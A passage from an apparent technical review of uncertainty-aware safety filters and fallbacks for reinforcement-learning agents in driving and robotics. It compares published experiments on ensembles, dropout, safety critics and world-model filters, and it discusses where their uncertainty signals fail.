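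Although the measured collision rate was 0.0%, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, because all five agents faced the same 1,000 crossings. The researchers also used the test crossings to vary the limits instead of first fixing them on other data, so a new set of crossings might produce a few collisions. On the other hand, the simulated cars ignored the truck, which raised the collision rates.

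### Filtering compared with cautious training

An agent can also avoid collisions by training for a high CVaR, and the study allows a direct comparison for IQN, which has a return distribution but no ensemble. Each row pairs two agents with similar collision rates:

| CVaR training | Collisions | Crossing time | Aleatoric limit after ordinary training | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
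| α = 0.75 | 1.0% | 34.2 s | 4.0 | 0.9% | 33.5 s |
| α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s | 3.0 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s | 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |

The filtered agent was faster in every row, by nearly six seconds at the lowest collision rate. This may be because a filter changes only the decisions whose uncertainty is above its limit, while CVaR training makes the agent more cautious everywhere.

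But the advantage disappears for EQN. With an aleatoric limit of 1.5, EQN collided in 0.3% of crossings and took 47.2 seconds. The IQN agent trained with α = 0.1 had fewer collisions and took 45.0 seconds. Hoel and colleagues say the two approaches give similar results, which seems right. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether it is more useful to change the limit without retraining or to use CVaR training and avoid the need for a fallback.

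### Faster crossing traffic

The researchers removed most of the randomness to test the epistemic limit on its own. The truck started close to the junction at 7 metres per second, with a clear view of the side roads. They then raised the top speed of the crossing cars from the 15 metres per second used in training to 25.

Without a limit, collisions increased markedly as the cars got faster. With a strict epistemic limit, collisions stayed close to zero, but more and more episodes timed out after 100 seconds with the truck still waiting. In one example, with a car approaching at 23 metres per second, the unfiltered agent pulled out and crashed, while the filtered one stopped.

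The timeouts occurred because stopping left the truck in the same uncertain situation. A person might wait for a longer gap and then cross, but this fallback cannot. On a real road, someone would have to take over or the truck would block the junction. The epistemic limit therefore replaced one kind of failure with a less harmful one, but did not enable the agent to handle fast traffic.

This test also showed that good driving in familiar conditions is no evidence that the filter will work in unfamiliar ones. In familiar traffic, the strength of the random priors and the number of networks had only a modest effect on performance. Even an ensemble without priors crossed reasonably well, with collisions in 3.0% of episodes. But in fast traffic, ensembles with weak priors or too few networks gave too little warning, and the filter missed dangerous situations.

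### Better training or a better filter

Uncertainty estimates can also improve an agent during training, separately from the filter. On the highway, with the filter off, the ensemble earned a slightly higher return than DQN and performed more consistently across ten random seeds. This difference came from training alone, probably because the ensemble explores more efficiently.

Abouelazm and colleagues report the two effects separately. Their agent drives through junctions in the detailed driving simulator CARLA, using camera images and laser scans instead of exact positions. During testing, the agent drives without the expert that advised it in training, but an optional guard can stop the car when the aleatoric uncertainty exceeds the 90th percentile of values recorded on separate validation runs.

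| Agent | Success, moderate traffic | Success, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IQN | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Trained with advice | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Trained with advice, guard on | 76.1% | 67.2% |

In moderate traffic, the guard added 2.6 percentage points, which is less than half the gain from the better training and smaller than the variation of about 5 points between runs. In dense traffic, it added 6.5 points, slightly more than the training. A second version, which used a different epistemic measure to decide when to request advice, also gained from the guard in dense traffic but not in moderate traffic.

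These gains can't come from just waiting, because a timeout counted as a failure. This also makes the test stricter than one that counts only collisions. The experiment extends the earlier results to agents that have to interpret sensor data. About a third of the crossings in dense traffic still failed with the guard on.

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty only for training in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, a study from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg. They trained simulated cars that all share one network, rewarding half of them for raising the uncertainty of their nearest neighbours, as measured by Monte Carlo dropout, while the other half learned to drive normally. This produced difficult situations that nobody had to design, much as the Swedish group had suggested in 2020. On nuPlan, a set of recorded traffic scenes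 not used in training, the share of cars that reached their goal without a collision rose from 97.97% to 99.12%.

The trained network doesn't need an uncertainty estimate when it drives, so none of this improvement came from a filter. But the collision rate on the more familiar Waymo scenes rose slightly, from 1.92% to 2.25%, although more cars reached their goals.

Marvi and colleagues also tested how well uncertainty predicts failure. Of the tenth of cars with the lowest uncertainty, 1.01% crashed, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 14.96% of the tenth with the highest. Uncertainty therefore ranked the cars by risk well, especially given dropout's weaknesses. But a filter that stopped all of the most uncertain tenth would mostly stop cars that were about to succeed, since 85% of them had no such failure.

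### Adjusting a safety layer instead of switching

A gradual response can reduce unnecessary stops. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise filters with a threshold and a predefined fallback for depending heavily on the scenario and on a hand-picked limit. Their car uses an ensemble of five networks, trained to maximise the average return over the worst quarter of outcomes, and a separate safety layer called a control barrier function.

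The layer works as follows:

1. For each obstacle, it calculates a margin, h, which is the squared distance to the obstacle minus the square of the smallest safe distance.
2. It predicts how the proposed steering and acceleration will change h.
3. If h would shrink too quickly, it finds the smallest change to the action that prevents this.

The car's uncertainty determines how quickly h may shrink. If the combined epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, the layer allows a faster approach than the standard formula would. Above the 95th percentile, the layer becomes stricter, and above the 97.5th it tightens twice as fast.

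Li and colleagues compared three versions at a simulated junction without traffic lights. A violation is an episode that ends in a collision or a breach of traffic rules. A frozen car is a car that runs out of time because it makes too little progress.

| Safety layer | Violations | Frozen | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 0.1% | 89.4% |
| Fixed | 4.6% | 86.2% | 9.2% |
| Adjusted by uncertainty | 4.5% | 3.2% | 92.3% |

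The fixed layer prevented violations mainly by keeping the car from driving. The adjusted layer had about the same violation rate but kept the car moving. In a harder test with denser traffic and only left turns, the adjusted layer reduced violations from 15.5% to 7.9% and raised the share of frozen cars from 1.2% to 5.8%. Greater safety therefore still comes with more delay, but much less than with the fixed layer.

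It's less clear how much of this is due to uncertainty. The researchers tuned the fixed layer for the fewest violations, which favours a very strict setting, and the car might have frozen less often with a looser one. The layers were also active during training. A car that hardly moves collects little experience, so the fixed version probably learned a worse policy as well as having a stricter filter. With Recovery RL, a threshold-based method, the car froze in 42.0% of episodes, but that threshold applies to predicted risk, so we can't learn much from this result about a threshold on uncertainty.

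Unlike a simple gate, the design also risks giving a car less protection than the standard formula would, because low uncertainty loosens the safety layer even when the agent is wrong.

In one demonstration, three crashed cars blocked the junction. The uncertainty rose sharply, the layer tightened, and the car slowed and crept past. The Swedish group's fallback would probably have kept the truck waiting at the line. As with the stopped car on the highway, though, a single scenario doesn't establish a success rate.

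### Recorded traffic and real vehicles

The delay can become severe, as a test on recorded real driving shows. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) studied a planner that scores 8,192 possible paths for the next four seconds and picks the best. The planner chooses a path much as a DQN chooses an action by its Q-value, though it was not trained by reinforcement learning. When the planner's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, a fallback replaced the chosen path with the nearest of 20 paths that are safe on average.

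With the best-performing uncertainty measures, the score for avoiding collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7 out of 100, but the score for progress along the route fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13, depending on the measure. If the paths the fallback left alone were typical, it replaced at least 85% of the planner's choices. Such a high rate suggests a badly placed threshold as much as a flaw in the idea. Sima and colleagues got most of the safety gain with little loss of progress by adjusting the planner's weights during driving to reduce its uncertainty. Two versions of this method scored 99.2 and 99.3 for avoiding collisions and 85.7 for progress.

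Agents trained by reinforcement learning have begun to drive real vehicles. *MILER* (2026) describes a policy trained in simulation that drove two vehicles around a 3-kilometre track, three times each, at 30 to 40 kilometres per hour and without human intervention. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy that ran on a small fleet in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. These drives tested the policies, not filters on value uncertainty. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the overwhelming majority of studies in the field remain in simulation, and researchers had tried uncertainty-aware decision modules only there.

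The review also warns that such modules double the computing time, but they can still be fast enough. On a powerful graphics card, the system built by Li and colleagues took 22 milliseconds per decision on average and less than 60 at worst, within the 100 milliseconds it has available.

Sensors are probably a bigger obstacle. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) points out that some simulator-trained policies rely on a perfect overhead view of the traffic that no real sensor can reproduce. The Swedish group's agents had a similar advantage, and in 2021 the group listed sensor noise as a question for future work. On a real truck, noisy or missing detections could make the networks disagree even in ordinary traffic. An uncertainty limit set in simulation might then stop the truck constantly, so designers would need to set it again with data from the real truck.

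## Filtering on predicted collisions and failures: experiments with robots

Most of the driving filters measured uncertainty about the whole return, which combines progress, comfort and safety in one number. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) objected that such an estimate mixes the uncertainties of several objectives. A filter meant to prevent collisions should use uncertainty about collisions.

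Suppose a robot earns points for progress and loses 10 for a collision. Three networks all predict that the left path is clear, but their predictions of progress are 4, 6 and 8 points. For the right path, they all predict 6 points of progress, but their predicted collision probabilities are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The Q-values are 4, 6 and 8 on the left and 6, 4 and 2 on the right, so their standard deviation is 1.6 on both sides. A limit on this standard deviation treats uncertainty about progress the same as uncertainty about a collision. If the networks predict collisions separately, the standard deviation of the collision probability is 0 on the left and 0.16 on the right.

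The drawback is that someone has to define a failure and record when it happens. In the experiments below, the labels come from a switch on a car's bumper, from a simulator or from a person who marks the moment a robot fails. A predictor trained on these labels can only estimate the risk of the kinds of failure they cover.

### Slowing down where the prediction is uncertain

A robot that learns to avoid collisions from its own experience has to collide first. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted those collisions to be slow enough to do no damage. Their robot chooses its actions as follows:

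1. For each planned sequence of movements, a network takes the current camera image and the sequence, and outputs a score f. The logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns the score into the probability of a collision during the sequence.
2. Several bootstrapped networks, each with dropout switched on, give a mean score f̄ and a standard deviation σ.
3. The robot computes a cautious collision probability, P = L(f̄ + kσ), where k sets how much uncertainty counts.
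4. It adds P × w × speed² to the cost of the sequence, where w is the weight on collisions.
5. It carries out the first step of the cheapest sequence and starts again.

The third step adds the uncertainty before applying the logistic function, because the function shrinks differences between scores when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. If three networks output scores of −12, −8 and −4, the probabilities are all below 2%, and their standard deviation is 0.008. With k = 2, adding the uncertainty to the mean probability gives about 2%. Adding the standard deviation of the scores to the mean score instead, and then applying the function, gives 19%, which reflects how much the networks disagree.

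Squaring the speed makes the robot slow down when it is uncertain. Suppose its target speed is 1.6 metres per second, each metre per second below that adds a penalty of 1 point, and w is 5. If P is 0.05 at every speed, the total penalty is lowest at full speed. If P rises to 0.2, the total penalty is lowest at 0.5 metres per second. The rule has no threshold and needs no fallback, which Kahn and colleagues consider an advantage over switching to a hand-designed safety controller.

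They first tested it on a simulated quadrotor (a small drone with four rotors) that had to fly past a cylinder using only a 16-by-16-pixel greyscale image. Without the uncertainty term, the drone nearly reached its target speed of 0.5 metres per second but hit the obstacle at high speed during training. As k increased, the collisions happened at lower speeds. With a large k, the drone also learned more slowly and never reached the target speed.

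These results could mean only that slower robots have gentler crashes. To check, the researchers replaced kσ with a constant, which makes the robot equally cautious everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced the final performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone performed far worse at its task. This is expected, because adding 100 to any ordinary score gives a collision probability of almost 1, whether or not there is an obstacle. A value between 10 and 100 might have done better, but the comparison is good evidence that the drone benefited from being more cautious where its predictions were uncertain. Raising the collision weight w without the uncertainty term did not make training safer either. If an untrained network wrongly predicts a collision probability near zero, multiplying that probability by a larger weight changes little.

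The researchers then trained a real quadrotor to fly around an obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. They used 5 networks instead of the 50 in simulation, because the drone had to decide in real time. A pilot took over whenever the drone was about to crash, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. With k = 2, the drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but its final flying was worse. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the drone may have settled on a poor strategy because nothing encouraged it to explore, or that its uncertainty estimates may have been too high, so it stayed too cautious.

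A one-tenth-scale model car crashed at full speed. After about 15 minutes of driving, it completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision, both with and without the uncertainty term. With the term, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second during training. Each version was trained only twice, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

### Steering around the uncertainty

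Slowing down is not always safe, for example on a highway or when someone is moving quickly towards the robot. Lütjens and colleagues therefore left speed out of the uncertainty penalty and had their simulated robot steer away from uncertain areas. The robot considers 11 possible motions with different headings. Five networks, each of which processes the recent positions and speeds of a pedestrian, predict the chance of a collision for every motion. Each network makes 20 passes with different units switched off, for 100 predictions in total, which took 32 milliseconds on a modest processor. The robot then picks the motion with the lowest cost:

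cost = λ Var(P) + 25 E(P) + 2t

Here E(P) and Var(P) are the mean and variance of the predicted collision probability, and t is the estimated time to the goal. After training, λ is 200. Suppose going straight has a mean of 0.05, a variance of 0.02 and a time of 5 seconds. Its cost is then 4 + 1.25 + 10 = 15.25. A detour with the same mean, a variance of 0.001 and a time of 6 seconds has a cost of 0.2 + 1.25 + 12 = 13.45, so the robot takes the detour, whereas it would go straight without the variance term.

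During training, λ starts at −50,000, so variance lowers the cost and the robot seeks out uncertain motions. A variance of 0.02 initially lowers the cost by 1,000, far more than the other two terms together contribute. λ then rises linearly to 200 and passes zero after 99.6% of the increase, so the variance term rewards exploration until near the end, when it becomes a penalty. In one test, an obstacle stood directly between the robot and its goal. With a constant λ, the robot never learned to go around it, and 80% of the runs ended in a collision. With a rising λ, it found a better policy after about five training sessions.

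The robot was trained with one simulated pedestrian who cooperated in avoiding collisions. For the main test, the researchers corrupted its observations in four ways that it had never met in training and compared it with the same robot without the variance term:

| Observations | Uncertainty relative to training | Collisions compared with the robot without the variance term |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | Similar |
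| Random noise added | 2.3 | Fewer |
| Pedestrian's velocity hidden | 3.8 | Fewer |
| One in five observations missing | 5.3 | Similar |
| Pedestrian's position hidden | 6.6 | Fewer |

The uncertainty rose in all four cases. Missing observations caused the second-largest rise, but the penalty did not reduce collisions in that case. It did help the robot reach the goal sooner. The size of the rise therefore did not predict how many collisions the penalty would prevent.

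A simpler test illustrates why the penalty can help. A network learned about collisions only from obstacles on the robot's right. When an obstacle was on the left, the network wrongly rated some headings into it as safe. But its uncertainty was high for just those headings and low for headings into open space, so a robot that avoids uncertainty would steer toward open space.

The most worrying result for a designer is that the uncertainty did not rise significantly when the researchers replaced the cooperative pedestrians with ones who made no effort to avoid the robot. They suggest that the new pedestrians may not have looked unusual to the network, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines from a distance, or that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty. The network might still predict well in the first case, but in the second the robot would be overconfident around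 the people most likely to walk into it.

### Disagreement about what to do

A collision predictor is a learned network and can be wrong. Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of the earlier robots in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and add that a predictor's output does not measure the policy's uncertainty about its choice. They also trained a collision network, but it performed well only when noise disturbed the robot's movements. They therefore measured uncertainty in the actions.

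Their PPO agent outputs a speed and a change of heading, each as a bell curve with a mean and a variance. The agent makes 20 predictions, either from one network with dropout or from 20 separately trained networks. The variance of the 20 means is the epistemic uncertainty, and the average of the 20 variances is the aleatoric uncertainty. The researchers also measured how much the network's internal summary of the scene varied between predictions, but didn't try to separate this variation into the two kinds of uncertainty.

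The robot stops following its policy when its uncertainty about the heading or the scene is above a limit, a pedestrian is close, and the two are still approaching each other. It then uses ORCA, a standard method for moving agents to avoid each other, and treats each pedestrian as having 1.5 times their real radius. The policy normally adapts to people's preferences, such as how much space they like, but the fallback ignores these to focus on avoiding contact.

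The agent had trained with a single pedestrian. The researchers then added noise to its observations or its movements, made the pedestrian up to eight times faster, or added more people, all in simulation:

| Disturbance | Rise in heading uncertainty, dropout | Rise, ensemble | Collisions prevented, dropout | Collisions prevented, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 400% | 36% | 100% | 79% |
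| Noisy movements | 134% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| Faster pedestrians | 175% | 0% | 56% | 16% |
| More pedestrians | 995% | 410% | 81% | 59% |

The rises are for epistemic uncertainty at the strongest disturbance, calculated from the average rates that Flögel and colleagues report.

Dropout beat the ensemble in every row, which is surprising because dropout's spread need not shrink as data accumulate. The settings probably explain part of this. The researchers trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 but raised it to 0.5 for the tests, and they found that a suitable rate was crucial. They also set the limits by hand after studying how the uncertainty responded to these disturbances. A strong response to known disturbances is useful for a gate, but it doesn't show that dropout would do as well with untested ones.

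The gate barely helped when the robot's movements were noisy, even though dropout's uncertainty more than doubled. The noise was added after the robot chose an action, so it presumably disturbed the fallback's commands as much as the policy's. In the other tests, the fallback had an advantage because the simulated pedestrians' movements, like its own, were based on ORCA. Real people may be harder to avoid. The number of prevented collisions also doesn't show how often the robot switched to the fallback when there was no danger.

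*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of signal for robots that handle glassware in a chemistry laboratory. The policies learn from expert demonstrations, not rewards, so there are no Q-values to compare. Each policy in an ensemble of 5, 10 or 15 proposes a movement, and the robot makes the average one. If the proposals differ too much for most of a fifth of a second, a rule-based controller takes over and finishes the task. The limits on disagreement are set at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the variance in successful runs.

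In simulation, with ten policies and the best of the three limits for each task, switching raised the success rate from 93% to 99% for lifting an object, from 69% to 97% for moving it to another instrument, and from 55% to 67% for inserting a vial into a rack. The large gain in the second task depends on having a controller that can do the job reliably, though more slowly. Where such a controller exists, the main reason to use the learned policy at all is speed.

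Switching did not reduce safety violations in the insertion task. A single policy dropped or badly tilted the vial in 62% of runs. An ensemble cut that rate considerably, but with the backup controller available it was still between 23% and 35%, depending on the number of policies and the variance limit. Most failures happened because the robot released the vial at a slight angle. The vial then toppled, and no controller could prevent it. Sometimes the vial sat badly in the rack but the variance never reached the limit. In the lifting task, the switch occasionally happened at a bad moment and the backup controller knocked the object over.

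Disagreement between actions also has a weakness that collision prediction avoids. If some experts pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policies may propose different movements even though both are safe. The policies may also all propose the same dangerous movement.

### A safety critic and a recovery policy

Kahn's and Lütjens's models predict collisions during one short planned motion. A safety critic instead estimates the risk of a violation at any later time, much as a Q-function estimates later rewards. Earlier methods such as SQRL and Recovery RL trained a safety critic and blocked actions based on its predicted risk. *SEVI* (October 2026), designed for robots that learn tasks by practising on real hardware, also tests how uncertain that prediction is.

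Let c be 1 if a violation occurs at the current step and 0 otherwise. The critic learns towards the target

y = c + (1 − c) γ Q_risk(s′, a′)

The factor 1 − c stops the calculation once a violation has happened. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in 42 steps gives a risk of 0.99⁴², or about 0.66. The real robot acts ten times a second and has a risk limit of 0.65, so an accurate critic would trigger the gate about four seconds before a certain violation. A 66% chance of an immediate violation gives the same risk, so the risk value alone doesn't show how likely a violation is or how soon it would happen.

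The critic receives images from two cameras, the robot's position, velocity and other measurements, and the proposed action. Like Kahn's predictor, it computes scores that a logistic function turns into probabilities. The gate uses the higher risk and the higher uncertainty from two copies of the critic. For the real robot, a person marked the first moment of failure in each recorded run, and all later steps counted as unsafe.

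The recovery policy learned from 150 human demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the real one. Its reward is the negative of the predicted risk, plus a term that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations. Its training does not use uncertainty. Because it only has to get the robot out of risky states, it needs far less data than a policy for the whole task.

Meanwhile, the task policy learns in the usual way from 50 demonstrations and its own practice, including the steps where the recovery policy was in control. There were three tasks:

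- **Block plucking (simulated):** pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.
- **Nut transport (simulated):** carry a square nut to a peg and fit it on.
- **USB insertion (real robot arm):** pick up a connector and insert it into a slot on a computer's motherboard, without pressing too hard or touching forbidden areas.

Each cell below gives the final success rate, followed by the average number of unsafe events during a whole training run. The two middle rows use the same recovery policy as the last one:

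| When the recovery policy takes over | Block plucking | Nut transport | USB insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67%, 270 | 52%, 450 | 71%, 56 |
| High risk, ordinary critic | 75%, 220 | 61%, 358 | 68%, 35 |
| High risk, evidential critic | 77%, 234 | 63%, 360 | 66%, 32 |
| High risk or high uncertainty, evidential critic | 81%, 154 | 67%, 310 | 83%, 15 |

On the real robot, adding the uncertainty test raised success from 66% to 83%. It also cut unsafe events from 32 to 15 per three-hour training run, or from about one every six minutes to one every twelve. Each method was run three times, and the gap between methods is large compared with the variation between runs.

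In the table, the evidential critic was no better than an ordinary one when the gate used only its predicted risk, so the improvement came from the uncertainty test. But uncertainty was not enough by itself. A gate that used only uncertainty had about 695 unsafe events in total over the three tasks, compared with 626 for a gate that used only risk and 479 for one that used both.

Added safety did not reduce task performance, which is unusual among the filters covered so far. A robot that recovers before a drop or jam can keep practicing, so it probably collects more useful experience than an unfiltered one. In one typical session, the robot with the uncertainty test reached 84% success after 175 minutes and took 7.6 seconds per insertion, compared with 69% and 11.4 seconds with an ordinary critic. The recovery policy took over less often as training went on.

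The researchers tested recovery from collisions, where the robot had to back off, separately from recovery when it was stuck and had to free itself, to see whether the benefit depended on one particular way of recovering. Success rose from 64% to 82% after collisions and from 64% to 83% when the robot was stuck, and unsafe events fell by about half in both cases.

The experiments still lack a comparison with a risk-only gate that intervenes as often as the combined one. Adding a second reason to intervene makes a gate stricter, but so would lowering the limit on predicted risk, and this comparison would show whether the second reason helps beyond that. Kahn's test with a constant penalty dealt with the same kind of objection. Changing both limits by 20% altered the final success rate by less than 9 percentage points in every task, so the robot's performance, at least, does not depend heavily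 on the exact limits.

### Unsafe runs the critic missed

The researchers also tested the critic without letting it intervene, by checking which complete runs it flagged as unsafe. To create the shifted conditions, they moved the cameras and objects in simulation, and added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables on the real robot.

| Task | Conditions | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
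|---|---|---|---|
| Block plucking | Familiar | 92% | 6% |
| Block plucking | Shifted | 73% | 12% |
| Nut transport | Familiar | 66% | 17% |
| Nut transport | Shifted | 48% | 17% |
| USB insertion | Familiar | 82% | 14% |
| USB insertion | Shifted | 57% | 9% |

In the shifted nut task, *SEVI* missed more than half of the unsafe runs. The robot can fail while grasping, carrying or fitting the nut, which makes failures harder to learn. A critic with dropout detected more, 55% of the unsafe runs, but also flagged 46% of the safe ones, so it was only slightly better than guessing. An ensemble of five critics detected 34% of the unsafe runs and flagged 15% of the safe ones. The uncertainty test during training also helped least in the nut task, where it reduced unsafe events by 14%.

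The last two rows are harder to explain. On the real robot, the critic detected fewer unsafe runs and raised fewer false alarms, although it should raise more alarms, including false ones, if epistemic uncertainty rises in unfamiliar scenes. The scenes were clearly unusual for the network, at least seven times as far from the training data as ordinary runs by a standard measure of distance between its internal features. Evidently, much of that unfamiliarity never pushed the uncertainty over its limit. The gate is therefore least reliable in the conditions it was designed for, although it still had the best balance of detections and false alarms in all six rows.

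Detection speed also matters, since a warning is no use after the connector has jammed. In the USB task, *SEVI* flagged unsafe runs after an average of 26% of the maximum run length, or about three seconds. The ensemble took 37%, or more than four seconds.

*Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2024) combined several safety filters and tested them on camera images from simulated road accidents. Ensembles of different kinds of filter classified situations and actions as safe or unsafe more accurately than their individual members did. The test used recorded data, so it didn't show how well the filters work when their own interventions change what happens next.

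### Looking ahead with a learned model

Other filters learn to predict the consequences of an action and then examine them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts how the code will change after each action. The filter can then use the model to test actions before the robot carries them out.

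The model can wrongly predict that an unsafe action will end safely. In one example, a simulated car had to stay out of a region that never appeared in the model's training data. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place in the next frame. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car enter.

Seo and colleagues therefore treat high uncertainty as a kind of failure. An ensemble predicts the next code from the current code and the action, and its disagreement gives the epistemic uncertainty u. The safety margin of a state is

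margin = min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}

where ℓ is negative in known failures, ε is the uncertainty limit and κ is a scaling constant. The value of a state is roughly the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from there on. Suppose the margins along the safest route are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, where the last is negative only because the model is uncertain. The value is −0.2, so the filter blocks the move that leads there, even though the uncertainty lies two steps ahead. *SEVI*'s target has no such term for uncertainty at later states.

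The ensemble has to use the action as well as the predicted outcome. The model tends to encode unfamiliar situations as familiar-looking codes, so in a test with the car, a detector based on the codes alone detected 56% of the unsafe states, compared with 95% for the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty.

The researchers also simulated block plucking, with a different set-up from *SEVI*'s, and ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

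| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Including epistemic uncertainty cut failures by a third, but the filter replaced five times as many actions, and in most of the runs where it prevented a failure, the robot still did not finish the task. The last filter, which did not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, prevented slightly more failures but was so cautious that the robot succeeded less often than with no filter. This is some of the clearest evidence from a robot task that the two are worth separating.

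The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm with the game Jenga, where a player pulls a block from a tower and places it on top. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had toppled the tower, but with a filter switched on. The tower fell less often when the filter accounted for uncertainty than when it accounted only for known failures. The method does not guarantee that the robot will avoid failure, and it assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that there are no visual distractions.

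A guarantee is the aim of Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*. Their filter, UPSi, looks for the smallest change to the agent's action that leaves a safe plan for the next few steps. For every step of the plan, it calculates a region that contains all the states the robot could reach, given the randomness in its environment. The whole region must be safe, and the last one must lie where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The model must also be sufficiently certain throughout, which the filter measures as

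certainty = aleatoric variance / (aleatoric variance + epistemic variance)

averaged over the dimensions of the state. If the aleatoric variance is 0.04, the certainty is 0.8 with an epistemic variance of 0.01 and 0.2 with an epistemic variance of 0.16. The measure always lies between 0 and 1, which makes a limit easier to choose. But it is relative. In a very noisy place, the filter accepts a larger model error than in a quiet one.

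The researchers proved that the calculated regions contain every state the robot can reach, provided that the model is unbiased wherever it is certain, that it does not underestimate the noise, and that the designers know how sharply the robot's behaviour can change. In simulations of a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a drone, agents using UPSi broke the safety limits less often while learning than agents using an earlier filter that ignored epistemic uncertainty, and they performed about as well as agents with no filter. The reduction in violations was larger for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum, probably because a model can be wrong in more ways when the state has more dimensions. But these tests used a simplified version of UPSi that the guarantee does not cover, and even this version is too slow for a real robot.

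## When the uncertainty signal misleads the filter

An action filter lets a dangerous action through if the uncertainty estimate is too low, and blocks a harmless one if the estimate is too high. The first mistake is usually more serious, and can happen when the networks in an ensemble agree but are all wrong.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested ensemble disagreement on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted a compressed version of the next camera image from the last three images and the planned action. The researchers changed the simulation partway through each of 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change.

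When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its normal size, but disagreement fell by 23%. An alarm threshold that flagged 5% of unchanged runs flagged only 2% of those on the slippery floor. An unexpected shove multiplied the error by 11, but two steps later disagreement was 26% lower than without the shove. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

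This happened because the networks ignored how the block had been moving. When the researchers replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, removing all signs of motion, the predictions hardly got worse, even on the slippery floor, where motion was the clue the networks were missing. During training, friction never varied and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current image and the action nearly determined what came next. The networks could therefore predict well without learning to use motion. Networks that all ignore motion cannot disagree about its effect, so Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied ensemble to solve the problem.

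The test covers one task and three briefly trained networks, although a fully trained model also ignored the motion. The networks predicted images, so an ensemble that predicts Q-values might respond differently. But it could just as easily ignore a clue that never mattered in training.

One remedy is to compare each prediction with what happens next and measure the error. On the slippery floor, this error doubled. It is known one step too late to help block the first bad action, but it can be used to make the filter stricter from then on.

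Networks can also agree because their training worked well. Suppose an agent learns in many simulated towns. In half of them, other drivers give way at a junction and crossing returns 10, while in the rest they don't and crossing returns −10. If the agent can't observe which kind of town it is in, the best estimate of the Q-value is 0, and every well-trained network will learn it. The networks then agree, even though watching one driver at the junction might reveal which kind of town it is.

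Young demonstrated this by training eight small networks to predict an outcome that was either 10% or 90% likely, depending on a hidden bit. During training, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true value stayed at 0.368. For the estimate to be correct, some networks would have to predict 10% and others 90%, but the training objective rewarded all of them for predicting 50%.

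### Out-of-distribution tests

A more direct way to check for missed dangers is to put a trained agent in out-of-distribution situations and see whether its uncertainty rises. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to two tasks. In a small grid with two rooms, the agent learned to walk from the left room to a goal in the right one, and the researchers then moved the start and the goal step by step towards opposite sides. In a lunar landing game, they moved the landing pad from the upper left to the lower right. They classified a state as out of distribution if the variance of its Q-value was more than one standard deviation above the training average.

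They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged states that are unfamiliar) and recall (the share of unfamiliar states that the method flags). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Uncertainty estimate | Grid | Lunar landing |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensembles, with or without priors | 0.674 to 0.958 | Up to 0.903 |
| Dropout with learned rates | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

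The ensembles did better as the changes grew larger. Their lowest score, for the smallest change, is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every state would score 0.667 if the familiar and unfamiliar groups were the same size. Dropout was unreliable even for large changes. Its uncertainty fell sharply between two versions of the grid, although the agent's return fell too. The limit of one standard deviation above the average would also be too low for most filters, because it would flag about 16% of familiar states if the uncertainty values follow a bell curve.

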